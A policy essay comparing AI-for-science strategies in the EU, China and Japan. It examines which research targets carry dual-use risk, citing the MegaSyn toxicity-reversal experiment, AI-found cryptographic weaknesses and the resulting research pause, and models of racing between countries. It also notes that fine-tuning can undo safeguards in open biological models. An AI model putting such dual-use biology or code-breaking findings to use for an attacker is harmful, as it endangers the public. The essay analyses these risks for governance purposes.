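The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025. Its main new institution is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that connects existing laboratories instead of building a new one. The Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) gives better cancer treatments and solutions to environmental problems as examples of what RAISE might achieve. These are hopes rather than targets because they have no numbers or deadlines.

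The Commission chooses its targets in the work programmes of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund. Officials draft the topics, and committees of national representatives give their opinion on them. The first RAISE call had two topics, according to HaDEA (2025), the EU agency that managed it. One covered AI in science generally but was aimed mainly at materials scientists, according to the Slovenian government (GOV.SI, *AI in Science RAISE 2026*). The other covered agriculture and environmental pollution.

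CORDIS's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, the official text for the pollution topic, says a field is chosen for being "strategic and promising". Applicants had to form a network of leading European laboratories with strong experience of using AI in research, but otherwise they had a lot of freedom. Research Connect's *Horizon Europe*, a guide for applicants, describes the topics as "intentionally non-prescriptive". For example, one network could propose to find pesticides that break down faster, and another to trace chemicals through rivers.

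This approach relies on scientists to know which problems are ready for AI. It also makes safety harder to assess at the start, because the Commission approves a field before anyone has written down the problem. Most of the checking must therefore happen when researchers apply with a particular project. Horizon Europe has ethics and security reviews for projects on any topic.

One EU rule does limit the choice of topics. The 2021 law that set up Horizon Europe restricted its research to civil applications. This would have ruled out challenges on designing nuclear weapons, like those on the American list, but not a civil project on how viruses infect cells, even if the results could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

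RAISE has modest funding. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) reports €100 million for five pilot topics over two years. The call that closed in April 2026 offered €27.8 million, according to Welcomeurope's *HORIZON EUROPE*.

Scientists may have more influence over the next topics. In June 2026, the Commission invited academics to apply by September to join an advisory board for RAISE, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). Its members will recommend research priorities, benchmarks and rules for running the institute, as Digital Watch's *European Commission opens applications for RAISE AI research advisory board* explains. The board comes too late to influence the first topics. It could recommend a safety criterion for later ones, although that is not one of its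 stated tasks.

### China

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its "AI Plus" policy in August 2025. Science and technology come first among the six areas where the government wants to spread AI, ahead of industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, coordinates the work.

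The policy's science section is mostly about methods. The State Council wants researchers to build large scientific models, share high-quality datasets and upgrade major research facilities with AI. It names biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G mobile networks as fields where AI and other technologies should advance together, but does not set a scientific problem for any of them. A laboratory could help meet the policy's main numerical targets without making any discoveries, because they measure adoption of new AI devices and agents: more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

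The priorities in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 are closer to targets. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies, including computer chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. Some of these are still broad, and "advanced materials" is about as broad as a British priority area. The list is mainly meant to make China more self-reliant, because foreign governments can cut off supplies of chips and instruments. The committee also wanted AI to change how scientists do research.

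China's funding agencies make narrower choices. In 2023, the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China started a programme on AI for science that focused on drug development, genetics, crop and animal breeding, and new materials, as well as basic subjects such as mathematics and astronomy. The AI Plus policy promises more financial support but gives no total for science, so China's spending is hard to compare with that of Britain, the European Union and Japan.

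In its AI Plus policy, China's State Council asks developers to guard against opaque models, false outputs and discrimination, and calls for a system to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies. These safety measures apply to AI in general and are not conditions for choosing a scientific field.

China's more relevant safeguards are in separate laws. Its biosecurity law, in force since 2021, divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk, and requires approval or registration for the first two. Ethics rules from 2023 require a second review by outside experts for some sensitive research, including the creation of new species that could seriously affect human health or the environment. An official could therefore make biomanufacturing a priority without considering its dangers, and a reviewer could still stop a particular project later.

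### Japan

Japan set its clearest target before the current wave of policies. In January 2020, the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, approved the first goals of the Moonshot programme. The programme is for hard problems whose solutions would matter a great deal to society. One goal is to develop, by 2050, AI robots that learn and act by themselves, including a system that discovers important scientific principles. The target for 2030 is a simpler version that can make discoveries in one specific field.

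This target has dates but does not name the field or define what counts as a discovery. A successful system could also work on many subjects, so reviewers would learn little about its risks from its first use.

Japan's more recent work focuses more on particular sciences. The science ministry, MEXT, leads much of the policy. In 2024 RIKEN, a large national research institute, began a programme to build foundation models for the life sciences and materials science. Both fields suit RIKEN's existing data and equipment, much as the American challenges suit the national laboratories.

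Japan also has a 2026 partnership with the US Department of Energy on AI for science. RIKEN and Argonne, one of the department's laboratories, had already agreed in 2024 to work together on the subject. Partners who share models and computers will probably look for problems that suit them both, so American choices may influence Japanese ones.

The Moonshot programme started with about ¥100 billion for all its goals, of which AI-driven science was only a small part. Newer work has its own budgets. The programme supports research on ethical, legal and social issues, and Japan's 2025 AI law refers to the risk that criminals could misuse AI. But the law relies mainly on guidance and cooperation, has no penalties, and does not cover how officials should choose scientific targets.

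### The five approaches compared

Like the American order, the other four sets of criteria allow governments to choose a dangerous field, because such a field can still be strategically important, suit a country's strengths and be ready for AI. The EU's restriction to civil research comes closest to preventing this, but it covers only the purpose of the work, not other uses of the results.

| | Who chooses | Stated criteria | How specific | Money | Safety |
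|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Energy Department, then White House and other agencies | National importance; AI can speed up the work | 33 challenges, few with clear measures of success | $293 million for the first project call; over $5 billion in wider commitments | No criterion for targets; separate rules for access and projects |
| Britain | Ministers and UKRI, with expert advice | National strength, fit with government strategy, scope for AI | Five fields and one dated mission | Up to £137 million, plus computing time | No criterion for missions; separate £165 million biosecurity programme |
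| European Union | Commission, with national representatives | Strategic and promising fields | Broad topics; applicants propose problems | €100 million for five pilot topics | Civil research only; project reviews |
| China | Party leadership, State Council and funding agencies | Self-reliance, economic growth, faster discovery | Broad fields; numerical goals for AI use | No total for science in AI Plus | General AI measures; separate biosecurity and ethics rules |
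| Japan | Council chaired by the prime minister; MEXT | Hard problems with large social benefits | Dated goal for automated discovery; broad fields | About ¥100 billion at first for all Moonshot goals | Research on ethics; AI law without penalties |

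## Which targets yield knowledge or tools that could be used for harm?

A target is most dangerous when work on it produces something that would help an attacker, is easy to copy and cannot be taken back. Several targets in biology fit this description, as does research on breaking codes. A target's stated purpose is a poor guide to its risks. For example, a team that wants to make safe medicines has to learn a lot about poisons.

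### A drug model that designed poisons

Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), using MegaSyn, an AI model that invents molecules for new drugs. MegaSyn normally rewards a molecule for acting on a disease and penalises it for being toxic. The researchers made it reward toxicity instead. It proposed more than 40,000 highly toxic molecules, according to Lu and Lewis's summary in *Governance strategies for biological AI* (2025).

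The researchers did not make any of the molecules the computer predicted. Some would probably have been fairly harmless or impossible to make. An attacker would also have needed ingredients, a working production method and a way to expose the victims. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI makes chemical attacks easy, but it shows that a small change can turn a safety feature into a way of finding poisons.

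The developers could not have avoided this by leaving toxicity out, because a model must predict which compounds are toxic in order to exclude them. Officials who choose faster drug discovery as a target are therefore also choosing better toxicity prediction. The plan for Britain's 100-day drug mission explicitly includes it.

### What a target leaves behind

Work on a target can leave behind data, models, automated laboratories and published results. Governments can take back some of these much more easily than others.

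Data often outlast the project that produced them. In the biotechnology challenge on the American list from February, officials want to combine genomes, images and measured traits to work out how genes affect living things. A crop scientist could use such a database to find genes that help wheat survive a drought. If the database also covered dangerous viruses, another group could train a model on it to predict which mutations help a virus spread. That group would need computing power and people who can train models, so a state or a well-funded organisation is more likely to do this than a lone amateur. The government could close the database later, but it could not delete copies people had already downloaded.

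Digitising old records can also make them riskier. Another February challenge was to turn eight decades of nuclear research, including classified weapons tests, into searchable data that computers can use in simulations. The Department of Energy planned access controls for the whole process. These would be necessary because a spy could copy a digital archive much more easily than remove a warehouse full of paper.

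Reusing a trained model takes less skill than reusing raw data because the training is already done. Lu and Lewis describe two models that work with biological sequences: ESM3, which designs new proteins, and Evo 2, which can design genomes as large as a bacterium's. Both are open source, so anyone can download them and the developers cannot recall them. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can block dangerous requests, ban a user or withdraw the model.

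Lu and Lewis point out that blocking the right requests is difficult because many useful tasks look much like malicious ones. For example, a vaccine designer and an attacker might both ask how a virus escapes the immune system. Developers of open models have to rely mainly on precautions they take before release, such as leaving some data out of training, but a skilled user may be able to add that data back by fine-tuning the model.

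It is also hard to find out how dangerous a biological model is. Testers can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but they would have to make a designed virus to be sure that it works, and making it could be the most dangerous part of the test. Lu and Lewis list several safer substitutes:

- Testers ask the model standard questions to measure its knowledge of dangerous subjects.
- They check how well it can guide somebody through a particular task.
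- They compare what people can do with the model and without it, which researchers call an uplift study.
- Specialists examine the model's output for anything that worries them.

These tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but they cannot prove that its designs are harmless. A government might therefore fund and release a model without anyone knowing how much it would help an attacker.

Access to automated laboratories is easier to revoke, because the robots stay in one building and the owner can cancel a user's account or turn off the power. The control software and written procedures are easier to copy, although a thief would need similar equipment to use them. Remote access is the larger concern, because a malicious user might split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking orders so that no technician sees the whole plan. A US commission on biotechnology has recommended that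 the National Science Foundation create "cloud laboratories", where researchers could remotely run experiments on shared robots.

Published results are the hardest to take back, because readers still know the contents after a journal retracts a paper. Even an announcement without details can help an attacker by revealing that a problem has a solution. This matters more when other people have capable AI models, because they can set those models to work on the problem.

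### Physical limits on misuse

Sceptics point out that a design on a computer does not hurt anybody. Lu and Lewis note that the output of biological models needs extensive follow-up, usually in a laboratory. A team might have to make hundreds of designs to find one that works, and each attempt takes materials, equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a book. An attacker also has to do this without killing themselves or alerting suppliers and the police.

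Evidence from automated chemistry supports the sceptics for now. In the Gemini 4 project, chemists still had to correct the AI's plan for the robotic laboratory. An attacker using a similar laboratory would have needed competent chemists, who might have asked what they were making.

These limits protect against some people more than others. A government weapons programme already has skilled staff and laboratories, so a better design might be what it lacks. An amateur lacks almost everything and might gain more from a language model that explains each step and helps when an experiment fails. In May 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that its latest model would give malicious users dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

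Some targets are also meant to remove the physical limits. Lu and Lewis describe closed loops in biology that would run with little human oversight. If researchers build them, these loops will save honest scientists years of work and make practical skill a weaker barrier to misuse. Officials who rely on that barrier today should not assume it will still exist when a ten-year programme ends.

### Codes that AI can break

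Cryptography research has no such barrier because it needs only mathematics and computers. Cryptography protects passwords, bank transfers and private messages, and researchers test it by trying to break it. Publishing a new attack can warn the public, help criminals, or both.

HAWK is a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a website or message is genuine. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most signature methods in use today. Experts had reviewed it for two years when, in July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's AI models, had found a much faster attack. The warning came while NIST, the US standards agency, was still considering HAWK.

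The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised them on managing the project.

The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to break a key fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but the designers would need to double the key size to restore the original security, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

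The discovery made the public safer because nobody depended on HAWK yet. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and shared its findings with the US government and industry before publishing them.

The model also sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher is unaffected. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They had no such trouble with the attack on HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* that anyone can run the code for such an attack and see whether it recovers the keys.

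Kratsios recommends using AI on problems whose answers are easy to check. In cryptography, easy checking also helps criminals. A criminal who steals a working attack can confirm within hours that it works, whereas someone who steals the design for a virus needs a laboratory to find out.

### Findings that were too dangerous to publish

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about tests of their unreleased models. Researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

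Three US government bodies had already issued a warning on 2 December, though they described the discoveries as no "immediate and widespread threat", Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government secrets, urged operators of national security systems to move quickly to cryptography that can resist quantum computers. The NSA did not say which methods were weak.

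Even this vague warning had large effects. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Google and Mozilla sped up their move to newer cryptographic methods, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. Every other capable laboratory could also learn from the warning that there was something to find.

Anthropic published one set of weaknesses in July and concealed another in December, although both came from using AI to test codes. An official who approved such research in the spring could not have known which kind of weakness it would find. The risk that a target yields something harmful can therefore change during the work, and a single review at the start would miss that change.

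### Should the research slow down?

The NSA's answer was yes, at least for a time. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause. The companies had not broken the main forms of encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

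VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. Reuters' anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had. They said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had been almost at a standstill since November. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

The NSA is considering further restrictions, according to Geo News. It might require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research at AI companies, demand to see important findings first, and limit what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks the government is right to make such decisions about code-breaking.

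The most prominent argument against slowing research comes from Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about publishing discoveries, because defenders may need time to repair their systems. But she opposes slowing legitimate research, because mathematics will not stay inside one country or a few companies, and adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. She also argues that cryptography deserves trust only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument does not depend on it.

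Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, puts the argument more bluntly: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The restrictions could also harm the people best able to help. One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

A pause could still be useful if it gave defenders time to replace weak systems before attackers learned about them, which depends on how far behind the attackers are. One of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a long pause by American companies would give Chinese laboratories time to find the weaknesses first.

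Goldwasser's case is unusually strong in cryptography because replacements already exist. NIST has approved standards that use different mathematics and are not affected by the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI found. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. According to Willison (2026), Green thinks there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already switching to new codes and can still test them.

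The argument is much weaker for biology. A company can replace a vulnerable code with a software update, but developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. A researcher who discovers how to make a virus more dangerous may therefore help attackers long before anyone can protect the public. This is one reason research on dangerous pathogens has its own oversight rules.

### Five American targets compared

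The Genesis Mission's challenges differ widely in dual-use exposure. The Department of Energy has not published dual-use ratings for them, so the ratings in this table are rough judgements based on its February descriptions.

| Target | What an attacker could reuse | Main limit on misuse | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | Data and models that link genes to traits | Laboratory skill and materials | High |
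| Autonomous laboratories | Robots, control software and procedures | The owner controls the machines | Depends on the experiments |
| Quantum algorithms | Faster ways to break codes | Today's quantum computers are too weak | Low now, perhaps high later |
| Materials for nuclear deterrence | Ways to make and purify weapons materials | Secrecy and scarce materials | Severe harm possible, but few people have access |
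| Water prediction | Forecasts of shortages | A forecast does not help to cause a shortage | Low |

In the biotechnology challenge, officials want to design "biology on demand", mainly to make fuels, chemicals and other products. They mention biosecurity once, as an area that would benefit. The work would produce data, models and automated experiments together, and an attacker could use each to make up for weaknesses in the others. Officials could reduce the risk considerably by limiting which organisms researchers study, for example to crops and industrial yeasts, but the challenge description sets no such limit.

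The challenge on autonomous laboratories spans several fields. Officials expect the laboratories to speed up work on materials and molecules for energy, computing, national security and biotechnology. A robot that mixes battery chemicals is not very worrying, but one that can work with any microbe a customer sends would be. It makes sense to consider this risk before anyone buys the equipment, because a laboratory built for batteries may be physically unable to grow a virus.

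In the challenge on quantum algorithms, officials want AI to discover algorithms without needing expert knowledge, and to turn descriptions in ordinary language into programs. They list uses in fusion, physics, chemistry and drug discovery, but do not mention code-breaking, which is one of the best-known uses for a quantum computer. AI-assisted findings that Anthropic published on 30 November already include a new quantum attack on some of the mathematics behind newer codes. Goldwasser says the attack would take astronomical computing resources to threaten any system in use today. Better quantum computers could make later algorithms more dangerous, and by then it would be too late to withdraw them.

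Research on materials for nuclear deterrence has a military purpose, and a leak of new ways to purify plutonium could help another state build a bomb. But officials already recognize the danger and protect this knowledge with secrecy, guarded sites and tight control of nuclear material. Sensitive knowledge is more likely to leak through software, because officials hope that civilian manufacturers of chemicals, energy equipment and aircraft will copy the new way of working, and somebody would have to remove the sensitive parts first.

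Water prediction is an example of a target with low exposure. Researchers would study the water cycle, including clouds, rivers and groundwater, to forecast supplies weeks to years ahead. A hostile government might use the forecasts to time an attack on a dam or to put pressure on a region that is about to run out of water. But it would gain little, because it would still need another means of attack, and local people could use the same forecasts to prepare.

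The nuclear challenge is obviously dangerous because its purpose is military, so it is probably better protected than the biotechnology challenge, which officials present mainly as economic policy. A safety check based only on alarming words would flag plutonium but miss the biological models.

### What a focus on danger can miss

If officials considered only exposure, they would choose water prediction over almost anything in medicine. Lu and Lewis object to this way of thinking. They accept that biological AI could help people make weapons and that governments may face hard choices. But they argue that the term "dual-use" encourages officials to weigh all the risks against all the benefits, and then to ask only how to limit the risks without losing too many benefits, which leaves nobody responsible for making sure the benefits arrive.

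Lu and Lewis want governments to pay for work that companies neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases. They also want projects as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. One proposal is to collect and sequence non-human life across America's public lands and use the data to train models. Another is a "Web of Biological Data" that companies, universities and governments would share.

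They also suggest that governments could develop safety tests for biological models, run them centrally and require developers to submit their models. Testing is expensive, and a small developer may not be able to afford it. Central testing could make models safer and save developers money, so a government would not always have to trade safety against progress.

The argument is persuasive against avoiding biology altogether. Resistant infections kill people whether or not anyone misuses AI, and a government that rejected every target with some exposure would leave those people without help. But it does not justify ignoring exposure, because two targets with similar benefits can have very different risks. For example, a programme to find new antibiotics could share its data on harmless bacteria widely while keeping its toxicity model on a secure computer. The shared data that Lu and Lewis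 propose would need similar decisions, since the features that make a database useful to every biologist also make it useful to an attacker, and nobody can recall it once it is released.

Lu and Lewis want scientists, technologists and the public to discuss these choices together. Officials cannot publicly describe every possible misuse without giving attackers ideas, but they can still ask people how much risk they would accept for a new antibiotic and who should be able to use the tools developed along with it.

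## Does naming a national target make a race more likely or more dangerous?

Naming a target can encourage a race if rival governments believe the first country to reach it will gain a lasting advantage. The race is most dangerous when a country can save a lot of time by taking fewer precautions. But keeping a programme secret does not reliably prevent a race, and there is little evidence so far that the Genesis Mission has changed what China does.

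### How a target could start a race

Suppose a government announces that by 2030 it will use AI to design new enzymes ten times faster. Officials in a rival country notice the money, the deadline and the speeches about national strength. They cannot see inside the laboratories, so they must guess how advanced the programme is and whether it has a military side. If they fear that it is advanced and military, they start their own programme, which the first government takes as proof that it was already in a race. Both governments then look for steps to cut, such as a month of safety tests before an automated laboratory handles a new microbe.

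Naming a national target may not set off a race. A rival may have started its own programme years earlier, or may prefer to wait and copy the results. An announcement can also calm a rival if it replaces a rumour about weapons with a public plan to make better detergents.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled how competitors trade caution for speed. They had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI, but they think the model also fits other technologies that give a large advantage to whoever gets there first. It has five main ingredients:

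- Capability: how good a team is at the work. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum, called µ.
- Safety: how many precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
- The number of teams.
- Enmity: how much a team minds losing. At 0, it does not care who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information: whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's.

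A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety of 0.6 has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity between teams.

For example, suppose country A has a capability of 0.8, country B has 0.5, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5.

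- If A chooses a safety of 0.8, its score is 0. B can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.5, which is worth almost 0.5 to B. Letting A win is worth only 0.4 (an 80% chance of something B values at 0.5). B therefore cuts corners.
- If A chooses a safety of 0.6, its score is 0.2. B would have to cut its safety below 0.3 to win, which is worth less than 0.3. Letting A win is worth exactly 0.3, so B has no reason to compete.

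A chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. In general, when everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If B's capability rises to 0.7, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If B's capability stays at 0.5 but enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 70%.

This table shows the average chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with a maximum capability of 1.

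| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger here, and so, more surprisingly, does more information. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks that a team without this information lacks.

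These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The most important assumption is that skipping precautions makes a team much faster. If the maximum capability were 4 instead of 1, skill would matter far more than cutting corners, and the risk of disaster from two bitter rivals who know each other's capabilities would fall from 67% to 23%. Other assumptions are that only the winner can cause a disaster and that the teams cannot make a deal about safety.

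Naming a target could affect several of these ingredients. It might persuade more countries to enter the race, and talk of "dominance" might increase enmity. A government can also choose a technology in which carelessness saves little time, as Armstrong and colleagues suggest. Carelessness probably saves little time in forecasting water supplies, because a careless forecast is a bad forecast, but a laboratory engineering microbes can get useful results faster by ignoring containment rules.

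### What if rivals can change their minds?

Countries can watch one another and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can change their pace at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. If the risk of disaster is low, they may race forever. At intermediate risk, they could end up either racing or going slowly together, and both outcomes are stable. Going slowly is easier to sustain when the danger is greater, safety research advances faster, or the companies care more about the future.

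At those intermediate levels, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public target might matter most there, because a government that declares a race gives its rival a reason to expect one.

Information also has a different effect when rivals can respond to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make it harder for companies to keep to a slow pace. This is compatible with the finding that ignorance is safer, because that finding assumes no deal is possible, so information only helps a team decide when to gamble. When rivals can make a deal, each side needs information to check that the other is keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

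*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human participants in a simplified race and found that falling behind made them develop less safely. This is only weak evidence about governments, which have more advisers and more to lose than volunteers in an experiment.

### The Manhattan Project

The United States did not announce the Manhattan Project, but fear of a rival still started it. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be able to build an atomic bomb. Germany had a uranium programme, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the programme stayed small.

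In late 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around then, because he had joined only out of fear of a German bomb. Almost all of his colleagues stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still at war with Japan, it had spent about $2 billion, and some of its leaders were thinking about the Soviet Union. The timing of the test was also political, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam. Officials did not warn people living nearby, and radioactive fallout landed on their ranches. Haste was probably not the only reason, since a warning would also have revealed the secret.

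Secrecy did not keep the Soviet Union out of the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one. Soviet spies later stole much of the design.

The Manhattan Project supports the idea that fear of a rival's programme can start a race, but it also shows that this can happen without a government publicly naming a target. Once a large programme exists, learning that the rival is far behind may not be enough to stop it.

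### The missile gap

The "missile gap" is a better example of the effect of public claims. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Many Americans believed the Soviet Union had, or would soon have, far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

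The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, American intelligence analysts used satellite photographs to help estimate that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Some earlier forecasts were in the hundreds.

The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that time, said in 1967 that the American force was larger than needed because planners had been unsure what the Soviet Union would do. The Soviet Union also expanded its force, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

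Governments exaggerate their scientific programmes. For example, the White House's figure of more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission may include research that agencies would have funded anyway. A Chinese planner who took the figure literally might ask for a bigger budget.

### Has the Genesis Mission provoked China?

American officials talk as if they are in a race. The president's order uses the word, and two weeks later Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told a House committee that China was "racing ahead to outpace us if they can" and that this was a race "we must and will win" (*Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, 2025).

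Gil's main worry is "strategic surprise", an advance by a rival so sudden and large that the United States could not recover. *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that he made this argument in April while explaining why the mission needed more money. The argument may still be right, but officials who want a larger budget have a reason to emphasise the rival, as supporters of American missiles did in the 1950s.

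Some Chinese readers took the signal seriously. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai described the mission as a "nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project". Another commentary, on the website China-US Focus, rejected the comparison, arguing that technology, talent and money now move freely and no country can monopolise them.

The best candidate for a Chinese response is a system of AI agents for scientists, which China launched about a month after Trump signed the order. It connects data, tools and computing power that were in separate systems. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presents it as a rival to the Genesis Mission. But China is unlikely to have planned and built it in a month. The same article describes the Genesis Mission as Washington's answer to China's AI Plus policy of August 2025, so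 each country can claim it is only responding to the other.

China's interest in AI-driven science also predates either policy, since it started its programme in 2023. *Inside China's AI for Science Strategy*, from the University of California research institute IGCC, reports that a leading Chinese scientist, explaining the programme, called such work critical for making the country's basic research more competitive. The programme did not begin because of American targets, though they may have made Chinese officials feel more urgency since then.

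It is even harder to tell whether either country has become less careful. The American targets lacked a test for dangerous uses from the start, so nothing China did later can explain the omission.

### Is falling behind the greater danger?

Supporters of the Genesis Mission think the United States would be in more danger if it did not compete. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, said at the same hearing that the country must not give up scientific leadership to its adversaries, "especially the Chinese Communist Party". The argument is most convincing for research such as code-breaking, where a country that finds a weakness first can read its rival's messages or repair its own systems before the rival attacks them.

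The Armstrong model partly supports this view, because a leader who is far enough ahead can take every safety precaution without losing the race. The United States could therefore argue that the safest plan is to get far ahead and then be careful.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) disagree in *Against racing to AGI*. They write about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), but much of their argument also applies to other technologies. They describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if both went slowly, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They object that this treats the rival's decision as fixed. If the United States races, China becomes more likely to race as well, so the United States may never gain a lead large enough to allow the extra caution.

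In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the loser's carelessness harms nobody. But in biology, an engineered virus that escaped from the second-best laboratory in the world would be just as deadly as one from the best. If falling behind makes people less careful, as the experiment found, a country that pulls far ahead may also make its rival more dangerous.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether reaching a breakthrough first is so valuable. According to Liu, Ding sees competition in AI as a long race to spread the technology through the economy, and thinks that spreading it depends on skills, infrastructure and links between universities and industry. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues that earlier industrial revolutions worked this way. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals,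 but the United States became the leading economy partly because it trained many more mechanical engineers, who spread new machinery across many industries.

If Ding is right, countries have less reason to skip precautions. A country that discovers a new battery material six months late loses little if its factories are better at using it. His argument would also support different targets, such as training scientists to use AI or building tools that ordinary laboratories can afford. Gil already wants the Genesis Mission to train tens of thousands of scientists and engineers.

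Ding's argument is about long-term economic power, so a government could accept all of it and still fear a sudden military advantage from codebreaking or weapons. Spreading AI tools widely also gives more people access to the dangerous ones, so biological design tools would need more care than software for managing a power grid.

### Which targets can countries share?

Countries find it easiest to share work when a rival's success does them no harm. Weather forecasting is the clearest case, because a Chinese forecast of a typhoon does not make Americans less safe, and every country needs measurements from beyond its borders. The World Weather Watch, which began in 1963, let the United States and the Soviet Union exchange observations for the rest of the Cold War.

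Disease is more complicated. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and supplied much of the vaccine, and the United States also gave major support. The campaign succeeded, but the Soviet Union was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon at the same time. Countries can share data on outbreaks and vaccines with little risk, but research on what makes a virus spread needs much more caution.

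Countries have long cooperated on fusion. The United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea are jointly building ITER, a huge experimental reactor in France. But a working fusion plant would be worth a lot of money, and governments have become more competitive as companies try to build one. Gil's testimony lists fusion under "energy dominance". A target to understand turbulence in hot gas would be easier to share than a target to sell the first reactor.

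Governments have reason to keep advances in code-breaking and weapon design secret, because these advances lose much of their value when the other side learns about them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages such secrecy and so makes a proper public debate about the risks harder.

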